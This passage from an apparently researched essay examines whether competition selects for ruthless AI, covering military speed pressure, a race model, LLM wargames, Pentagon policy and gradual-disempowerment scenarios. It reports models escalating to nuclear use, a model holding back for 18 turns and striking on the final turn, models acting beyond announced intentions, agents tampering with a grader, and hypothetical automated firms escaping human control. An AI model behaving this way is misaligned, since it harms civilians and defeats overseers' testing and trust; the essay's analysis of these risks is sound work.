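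Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how his country should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. The question is hard because speed can make up for poor accuracy. Suppose one side's officers take 20 seconds over each shot and pick the right target 95% of the time, while the other side's machines take two seconds and are right only 60% of the time. In a minute, the officers make three decisions, almost all correct. The machines make 30, with 18 correct and 12 wrong. The machines hit about six times as many real targets, so their side probably wins the exchange.

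That side's view of the result depends on what the 12 mistaken shots hit. If they hit nothing, the commander has wasted some ammunition. If they hit his own troops, he will want a better machine. If they hit civilians in another country, his concern will depend on the law, politics and his conscience. The harm to those civilians is an externality, like the factory owner's pollution, and competition gives him little reason to correct it.

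Speed alone does not make a system ruthless. A machine can check a target against a list of hospitals in a few milliseconds, so this constraint barely slows it in combat. Pressure for speed threatens the constraints that take longer, such as asking a person for permission, waiting for a second report or giving an opponent a chance to surrender.

Fast systems could also cause a disaster while staying within every constraint their owners set. Scharre compares the danger to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before anyone understands why. In a "flash war", two countries' systems would escalate a clash in the same way. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too violently, but nobody has the authority to suspend a war. This danger is serious, and it could arise without any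 selection for ruthless systems.

Scharre describes several limits on the pressure to delegate. Senior American officers say they want to keep humans "in the loop", although official US policy does not require it. When he spoke, more than three and a half years into Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, there were tens of thousands of drones at the front and people still controlled most of them remotely, though perhaps only because the technology wasn't ready. He also told Rodriguez that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide how much militaries delegate, but that armed forces never really know what works until they fight. Most armed forces rarely fight, so in peacetime they select systems mainly through exercises, budgets and procurement rules that people design.

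Sometimes a country benefits from delay. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned correctly that the alarm was false, because a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not pass the warning on to his superiors. Scharre doubts that an AI system would have judged as well, because there is no data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train it on. The case for delegating decisions to AI is therefore strongest for frequent decisions with small consequences, such as whether to shoot down a rocket, and weakest for a decision that a government would make only once.

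### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known mathematical treatment of competitive pressure, concerns the people who build AI. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. The model was designed for that race but, according to the paper, fits any technological race with a large prize for coming first.

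- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- With probability s the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
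- If a rival's AI works, a losing team values that at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, because differences in skill will usually decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

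Suppose two teams are complete enemies (e = 1), µ = 1, and at first nobody knows how capable either team is. Both teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains sd. But the wins it would have had anyway, half of the total, are now more dangerous, so it loses d/2. The gain and loss are equal when s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%, even though both teams would prefer a safe AI of their own to a dangerous one.

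If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, because a weak team can compete only by taking fewer precautions. The more capable team wins. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, since otherwise the follower could overtake it by taking none. The lead averages one third, so the risk is again 67%.

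The model's general formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases. Each row after the first changes only one number.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ of 3 instead of 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

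Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of skill, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk.

The effect of information is more surprising, since ignorance is safest throughout the table. Rival countries spend large sums to find out what the other side can do, and in this model success would make both sides less safe. Secrecy isn't a simple remedy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it makes trust harder to build, and trust reduces enmity. The third row also shows that, between milder rivals, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

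These risk estimates are unreliable because they depend on µ, which nobody has measured for AI. With µ = 1, complete safety sets a team back by as much as the whole difference between the most and least capable competitors. If it set a team back by only a twentieth of that difference (µ = 20), two bitter enemies would face a risk of zero if they knew nothing, 0.3% if each knew its own capability, and 4.9% if both knew everything. The model therefore supports claims about what raises or lowers the risk, but not about whether the risk is large.

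The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong page about the paper, objected that an AI system may have to be safe in some respects to be effective, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection applies strongly to weapons, because a missile that might turn back on the side that fired it is a poor weapon. Armstrong and colleagues mention refinements such as unequal enmity, uncertain information and a race that unfolds gradually. The model also has only one race and one winner. That simplification matters at least as much for armed forces, because a country that comes second in AI still has its army, its allies and perhaps its nuclear weapons.

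Finally, the model describes reckless developers whose AI either works or fails. It gives a good reason to expect that frightened governments will knowingly accept danger. The selection argument also requires that the systems they accept will tend to be ruthless, which the model does not address.

### Language models in simulated wars

Wargame experiments give more direct evidence of how AI systems behave. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. Eight copies of the same language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

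The countries did not become significantly more peaceful over the two weeks in any combination, and military capacity grew with every model. GPT-3.5 was the most warlike of the ordinary models. Its average escalation score in the peaceful situation rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Rivera and colleagues report this as a 256% increase, but it is 156%. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

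The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, and it once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The later training had evidently made a large difference to the ordinary GPT-4. An armed force might want to remove some of the restraint that this training adds, but this version was also too erratic to be of much use to a commander.

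All of those models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three later ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

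At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds and its win rate against the other two models.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
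|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a simulated accident escalated to all-out war.

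GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to selection. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. An armed force that chose between these two ways of playing by counting wins would pick the one with more nuclear use.

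The game's rules, however, accounted for much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The experiment therefore shows that current models can find and follow a violent strategy when the scoring favours one, much as the agents in the vending-machine tests found price-fixing, but it can't show that escalation wins wars.

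Even so, the models showed some restraint. Claude stopped short of all-out war in every game. When GPT-5.2 finally used nuclear weapons, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. Payne suspects that its training created a high threshold for violence that looming defeat could overcome, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Such a constraint makes a weapon hard to test. In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the final turn, so an examiner who stopped watching after turn 18 would have passed it.

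Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert, and Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames, doubt that such results reveal much about war. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the point of a wargame is to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only about language models. They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to back down or live with defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts will probably sound fierce. If this explanation is right, the models' aggression comes from their training data, and military competition has not contributed to it so far.

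The models' behaviour may also have come from the roles they were assigned. Payne gave one of his two leaders a reputation for cunning, dramatic gestures and a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. He answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either part, so the script did not dictate the behaviour. That is a fair reply, but it does not show whether the same models would act this way if they were connected to real weapons. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but nobody knows whether the models treated the scenario as real.

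No one proposes to use language models as Payne's game did. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that armed forces already use such models to advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). It therefore matters how people respond to aggressive advice. Computer Weekly points out that Payne's study did not examine this. A more useful experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendations, and test whether the recommendations led them to choose more violent actions.

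### What the Pentagon has asked for

American policy in 2026 explicitly favours speed. On 9 January the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo in which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. The department issued two related memos the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors.

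Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is almost a statement of the race model, since a government is announcing in advance that it will favor speed over precautions. He doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk. "Imperfect alignment" could describe a chatbot that formats a report badly or a drone that misreads an order, and the case for haste is much stronger for the chatbot.

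Several of his orders would affect which AI systems spread through the armed forces:

- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys.
- Decisions about which AI projects to fund and which to drop will rest mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact".
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
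- Officials are to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing, evaluation and certification. This could mean quicker tests or fewer of them.

The department has written down what the selection argument would call its standard of fitness, which is that a system spreads if people use it and it helps the mission. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy*, an opinion article in Inkstick, criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is somewhat unfair, because a weapon that keeps failing will presumably score badly on mission impact. But the memo does not define mission impact, and usage is far easier to count.

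In his interview, Scharre warns about counting what is easy to count. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they supplied, so they supplied a lot, much of it bogus. A unit that keeps its budget by using AI heavily has a similar reason to use it whether or not it helps.

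Hegseth also wants models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gives officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This removes the side constraints that developers impose on their customers but leaves the law in place. The change need not make any system ruthless, since a model that obeys every law of war would satisfy it. But it does reduce the number of people who can refuse a use, because the developer no longer has contractual grounds to object if a government misreads the law or changes it.

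Rivera and colleagues recorded that, as recently as the beginning of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited the use of their models for violence, high-risk decisions or military purposes. Axios later reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that this had led to a standoff between the company and the Pentagon. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems.

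The standoff is a good test of market selection because the buyer is very large and has said publicly that it dislikes suppliers' restrictions. A company that keeps its restrictions may lose contracts to one that doesn't, and the more permissive company's models would then spread through the armed forces. But the dispute also shows that a supplier can resist for a time, and how long probably depends on how far its models are ahead of the alternatives.

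The memo justifies haste by referring to "adversaries" and never names China, though China is the rival Americans most often mean when they discuss an AI race. American documents are also weak evidence of Chinese intentions. Scharre, who has written at length about the rivalry, thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and he sees a competition over which country's military organisations can learn to use the technology well. If he is right, neither side gains much from a system that its own officers distrust and refuse to use. But governments act on what they believe about each other. A general who thinks the other side has abandoned human approval feels the pressure of Work's question even if it has not.

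### Ruthless towards enemies or towards everyone

A weapon can be very lethal without being ruthless in the sense used here. If its orders permit it to kill enemy soldiers, it breaks no side constraint by killing them. The relevant constraints protect others, such as civilians, prisoners and neutral countries, or reserve certain decisions for a human commander.

Armed forces have strong reasons to keep the constraints that preserve commanders' control over AI systems. Experts on nuclear weapons describe an "always/never" dilemma, in which the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Any army would like its AI systems to meet a similar standard. A system that kept fighting after a ceasefire to improve its score could draw its own government back into war. Boudry and Friederich's point about domestication is most convincing here, because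 armies have long selected and trained horses, dogs and recruits for obedience, rejecting any that bolt under fire.

Armies have weaker reasons to keep the constraints that protect foreigners than those that protect their own troops. When an automated weapon kills soldiers on its own side, their comrades and families demand an explanation, and the army usually tries to fix the fault. A villager in the enemy's country has much less influence. A harmful trait dies out only if people correct it fast enough to cancel its advantage, and an army could easily correct faults that kill its own troops this fast but be too slow to correct faults that kill strangers. Military courts, allies, journalists and the laws of war all push armies to correct the second kind of fault faster, though how much they do so varies greatly between countries. On balance, military competition seems more likely to favour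 systems that obey their commanders and are careless of outsiders than systems that are ruthless towards everybody.

That would be bad for outsiders, but it would not by itself threaten humanity, so the selection argument needs some way for the carelessness to spread. One possibility is that a system mistakes friends for enemies. The automated Patriot air-defence system was involved in several incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American forces fired on their own side. A system designed to spare friends and attack enemies protects only the friends it identifies correctly.

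Human approval can also become a formality. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes most military AI as decision support, but reports concern that people who approve targets may have too little time to assess the system's recommendations. If ten officers each work eight hours a day and a system proposes 600 targets daily, an officer has eight minutes to review each one. If a better system proposes 6,000, that falls to 48 seconds. The system's standards would then determine most of the outcomes, even though nobody had decided to remove the humans and a person still approved every strike. If those standards disregarded harm to outsiders, no other check would prevent it.

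Deception is a less certain route. Armed forces will want systems that mislead the enemy, and Payne found that current models do this without instruction. At low levels of violence, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it moved towards nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had said it would. A system with this skill could also mislead its own headquarters, for instance by reporting a failed strike as a success, much as OpenAI's agents tampered with their grader. But Payne did not test whether the models were honest with their own side, and human spies often deceive foreigners for years while remaining loyal to their employers.

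Because the armed forces depend on commercial AI, military demand could affect civilian models, and civilian demand could equally affect military ones. In his memo, Hegseth promises to give the department's three million staff access to leading American models. If soldiers and civilians use the same family of models, and a developer loosens its limits to win a military contract, the looser version might become the basis of its other products. But civilian customers vastly outnumber military ones, and a company that trains its models to be honest for civilians will tend to deliver honest models to the Pentagon too.

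An obedient system attacks whomever its commander designates, and no amount of testing will change that, so people are safe from it only while the commander regards them as friends. A human army can refuse to fire on a crowd of its own citizens, and such refusals have ended governments. Officers who buy perfectly obedient machines may be eliminating the danger that a weapon will rebel while making every other kind of restraint depend on whoever gives the orders.

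## How people could lose their leverage without a takeover

A government that relies on human soldiers has to think about which orders they might refuse. Governments and companies also rely on ordinary people as workers, customers and taxpayers. This gives people leverage, because they can get better treatment by threatening to strike, buy elsewhere or leave the country. Most people seldom do any of these things, but ministers and employers know that they could.

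Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend. If half the population stops working and buying in protest, up to 40% of the revenue is at risk, and few governments could hold out for long. Now suppose AI systems do most of the work, and taxes on the companies running them supply 95% of the revenue. The same protest puts only 2.5% at risk. The citizens still have all their rights and may well be richer, but the government could ignore them without losing much revenue.

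People's leverage matters for the selection argument because ruthless systems with an advantage die out only if somebody corrects them fast enough, and outsiders may have to force the owners to do it. If outsiders lose their leverage, correction may become too slow even though everybody can see which systems do the harm.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how such a loss might unfold in a multipolar scenario, one with many powerful parties instead of a single dominant one. Critch tells several versions of a story about a "production web" of automated companies. The basic version has six stages.

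1. Software companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't automate heavily begin to fall behind.
2. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
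3. Most firms in the web replace all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
4. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits get nowhere, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
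5. People finally agree that the companies are pursuing objectives that conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The companies no longer have any need to appease people.
6. Resources that people need but machines can do without gradually run out, until people can no longer survive. Critch's examples are "arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen…", and the list trails off there.

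In another version, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, the governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is the most convincing part of the story because it doesn't require anyone to act foolishly. Once the web supplies most of the food and electricity, shutting it down would hurt the people the governments were trying to protect.

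A faster version of the scenario reaches the point of no return in less than two years. Autonomous programs that hold money and sign contracts make deals with almost every major company. One program builds free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might complain about falling property prices receive free cars and yachts. The gifts illustrate indifference well because they make sense only while people can still obstruct the builders, so people live very well only until their consent stops being useful.

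A reader of the post objected that people own companies. A firm that is loyal to its shareholders can automate just as fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently. When would it use its resources against their interests? Critch avoids the question by assuming that the firms are not loyal. Their official aim is to maximise production, but their real objectives lie in opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to produce profitable behaviour. Competition explains why automated firms spread, but not why disloyal firms would beat loyal ones.

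### What makes the process robust

Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result no matter which people, firms or machines carry out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different friends may also lead at different times without changing the destination, which makes it agent-agnostic.

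In the production web, competitive pressure to produce leads each version of the story to the same outcome. The versions differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and in whether firms abandon the banks or the banks automate. Critch describes the pressure as a control loop. If one firm slows down to keep people in charge, its rivals take its business and the economy keeps automating.

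Correcting or closing a single company may therefore achieve little. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than just one person, and Critch thinks the same may be true of dangerous economic processes. He recommends giving individual systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, but also reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and creating more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He adds that some robust processes are good, and suggests that competition to find better regulation could be one.

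The concept is useful, but the stories can't show that the real process is robust, because Critch wrote all of them and gave them the same ending. He could just as easily have written one in which large investors insist on human-run banks and the web never forms. Pressure also differs between industries, and Critch cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. A better test would be whether automation continues in a real industry after several leading firms resist it together.

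### Gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a similar decline in 2019. His essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes humanity "going out with a whimper", according to *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) now give the fullest version of the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that small, steady improvements in AI could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden jump in ability or any system seizing power.

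People have some explicit control over these institutions, for instance when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions also serve people because they need human participation to function, though this influence is less visible. AI could weaken both kinds of influence at once.

People who lose their wages also lose much of their power as customers, because companies produce for whoever can pay. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which robots with legal rights become the world's main producers and consumers. Share prices rise because robots serve other robots, whether or not people prosper. Humans eventually become a minority of voters too, though legislators could prevent this by not giving robots the vote.

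People could start to lose economic leverage while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that unaided workers will probably face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from AI alone. The people in these teams could accept so many of the AI's suggestions that the work no longer reflects their own values. If such teams are cheaper or more capable, they will still outcompete unaided workers, and important work will drift away from what people value even though a person signs off on all of it.

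Culture has depended on people to create, remember and repeat it. A belief that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them. This check weakens if AI systems write and spread such beliefs too. AI systems could also use information about people's weaknesses to manipulate them. Officials, soldiers and taxpayers also become less necessary to the state. Kulveit and colleagues foresee an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which democratic participation has little effect.

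When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. For example, a bill to make data centres give up electricity to homes during heatwaves would have a good chance of passing while households pay most of the taxes and buy most of the newspapers. Twenty years later, AI companies may pay most of the taxes, finance most of the news and supply the energy ministry's forecasting software. The bill could then fail without anyone lying or breaking a law, and the companies would have more money for the next dispute.

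Oil-dependent countries offer a rough comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by taxes on AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as has happened in "rentier states", which earn most of their income from natural resources. The paper claims that most citizens of its examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil money to provide many citizens with jobs and services but gives them little say in government. These cases are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will lose their income. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass the necessary taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

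Kulveit and colleagues call the end result an existential catastrophe even if people survive it, because humanity could never recover its influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence that people have no realistic way to restore. Dependence alone does not meet this definition. For example, a city depends completely on its water company, but the council can usually replace the managers. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that the loss of influence is a problem but doubts that it alone threatens humanity's existence.

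### Whether ownership would protect people

In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, the most persistent objection concerns ownership. One commenter expects that AI systems will mostly do what their creators intend, that societies won't give them strong property rights before trusting them, and that the great powers will avoid all-out war. If so, people will still own the capital and can redirect the AI systems that work for them. The commenter thinks the likely danger is that a few people will gain too much power, not that everybody will lose it.

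One of the paper's authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that serious disempowerment was possible even if none of the three expectations failed completely. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and a chief executive who notices a harmful practice can't end it alone if every competitor does the same. The commenter answered that people are happy to own shares because companies generally serve their shareholders. That is a good answer for shareholders, but it doesn't apply to people who live on wages and own no shares, and a company can serve its shareholders while harming outsiders, as in the chief executive's case.

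Even companies that stay loyal to their shareholders might lose ground, because people spend money. Suppose two equally efficient firms each earn 10% a year on their assets. One pays out 3% to its shareholders and grows by 7%, while the other has nobody to pay and reinvests everything. If they start at the same size, the second is about four times as large after 50 years and 16 times as large after 100, solely because it reinvests what the first pays out.

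Another commenter quotes a similar calculation. If unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to gaining influence over the future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI gets nearly 10% of the influence. The commenter considers this a limited loss because people who care about the future can save as large a share of their resources as an AI does. The quoted passage also suggests that a majority could tax the savers. The tax is the better protection, because most people will never save everything they earn, but it works only if the majority can still make the largest firms pay.

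### When people cannot afford land and energy

People could also own property and still run short of necessities. In 2017 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed what might happen if people failed to assert ownership of AI systems at least as intelligent as humans. They compared the result to Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until scarce resources limit it. Humans turn food and housing into more humans, a process that improves very slowly, while AI turns energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

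At first people benefit from this, since the machines produce cheap goods and compete mainly for materials such as silicon that people hardly want. As AI systems multiply, they also bid for land and energy, which are limited. A household that earns $30,000 a year might spend $12,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If its income stays the same and those prices rise by 5% a year, these essentials will take up its whole income after 19 years. Other goods, such as software, might be almost free by then, but they can't replace food.

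Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could shrink without people starving. Many people might choose to have fewer children than they wanted because they couldn't afford enough space and education for more. The decline would look like a series of private choices, so it might never produce the kind of emergency that moves governments to act.

The household in the example rents its home. A family that owned its house and some farmland would be much better off, because its property would rise in value along with prices. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that people could survive on a sort of reservation if the law barred them from selling their land to AI systems. Because energy gets used up, people would also need permanent rights to a regular supply or an income that kept pace with prices. The ban on sales matters because people may be less patient than machines and the machines could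 offer more. If land earns a family $5,000 a year and an AI company offers $500,000 for it, many families would accept, and their grandchildren might inherit neither the land nor the money.

This protection depends on somebody enforcing the law. While people and machines are fairly close in intelligence, Korinek and Stiglitz think people could defend their ownership by threatening to switch the machines off. If the gap became too wide, people might be no more able to enforce their property rights than a two-year-old is against adults. Their reservation therefore assumes that superintelligent systems would respect property rights.

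### Votes, resistance and time

Citizens of a democracy could vote for the protections they need. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, makes this argument. According to the paper, someone must receive the profits from automation, so governments can redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. The paper argues that the remedy for other kinds of disempowerment is political, since humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

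People would probably keep the legal right to vote, but that doesn't guarantee their votes could achieve much. In the LessWrong discussion, the author who replied about ownership also argued that politicians already leave harmful systems in place when their own incentives favour it, and that the mechanisms that keep governments friendly to their citizens are fragile. The first commenter was not satisfied, and asked why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop the country spending its wealth on machines while people went hungry. The commenter wanted a story with plausible steps that ends with AI in control, rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Critch's version with the loosened regulations comes closest, since a government that kept its promise would lose business to its neighbours, but it still requires every important country to give way.

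Slow change should also give people time to react, but they would have little to complain about during the years when they had the most power to act. Suppose the automated part of an economy starts at 1% and grows by 30% a year, while the part run by people grows by 2%. The automated share is about 10% after 10 years, 50% after 19 and 90% after 28. People would run the larger part of the economy for almost two decades, which is longer than many democracies have needed for major reforms. But the part run by people also keeps growing, and by the 28th year it is 74% larger than at the start.

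Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people who were losing their leverage would protest. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the driving force and society as passive. In his reading, the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and nothing counteracts them. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and Jedlička points out that the professionals whose jobs are now at risk may organise better than earlier workers could. He also objects to the prediction that disempowerment will be "global and permanent". He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in the European Union, China and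 the United States because their institutions are so different.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues give little space to open conflict, and assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would prevent a revolution. But resistance can fail. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs screenwriters, so the most effective protests would be early ones. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defence, much like the people governments would have to fight in Critch's story. Differences between countries are more reassuring, since one country that kept its institutions under human control could show others how to do it, if it didn't become too poor or too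 weak to defend itself.

### Whether this route needs ruthless systems

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says he believes that people could lose control even if every system did what its developer and user wanted. He calls gradual disempowerment the default outcome in that case, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubts that such a failure is plausible if developers can align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. The commenter reasons that an owner could then ask the system what was going to happen and, if the answer was something terrible, how to prevent it.

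A third commenter says this might not be enough because people want things that conflict, such as a safe future and a quiet life today. Someone who prefers not to think about a distant danger may tell an AI system to get on with the job, and a system that obeys is following that person's wishes even if the person later dies as a result. Developers could build systems that insist on telling users unwelcome truths, but customers might prefer a competitor's product.

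Most people could lose their leverage even if no AI system is ruthless. A payroll program that follows every law and side constraint still reduces the need for clerks, and thousands of such programs would make a general strike less of a threat. This requires only cheap, capable AI and institutions that have to compete, so the danger remains even if ruthless systems don't spread faster than others.

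It is much harder to see how the owners would also lose control if their systems remained obedient. They would have to miss the danger, ignore it or fail to agree to stop, and a few owners with secure land and energy could survive while everyone else declined. Ruthless systems would remove that exception because they would stop obeying their owners whenever obedience got in the way. They would also look for ways around the taxes and bans on land sales that might protect everyone else.

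## What indifferent systems could do to human habitats

In Critch's production web scenario, people eventually run short of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, although nobody set out to deprive them. Whether that could happen depends on physical facts that are mostly irrelevant to the earlier steps of the argument, such as how much heat the Earth can radiate into space and how quickly factories can build more factories.

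### What machines need and people do not

Machines need energy, materials, land and a way to get rid of heat, but not food, drinking water or breathable air. A factory owner who poisons a valley usually loses workers and customers, and he needs a habitable place to live too. If machines did all the work and bought all the goods, these constraints would not apply. The damage would be an externality, and a system could make a place unliveable by choosing the cheapest way to do its job.

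Suppose an automated company wants to build a copper smelter. It could build beside a town of 50,000 people, where the fumes would make their homes uninhabitable, or in the desert, where transport would cost $10 million a year more. A system that gives no weight to the residents would choose the town, saving $200 a year for each person it drives out. It would choose the desert if the ore were there, so the residents' safety would depend on where the ore is.

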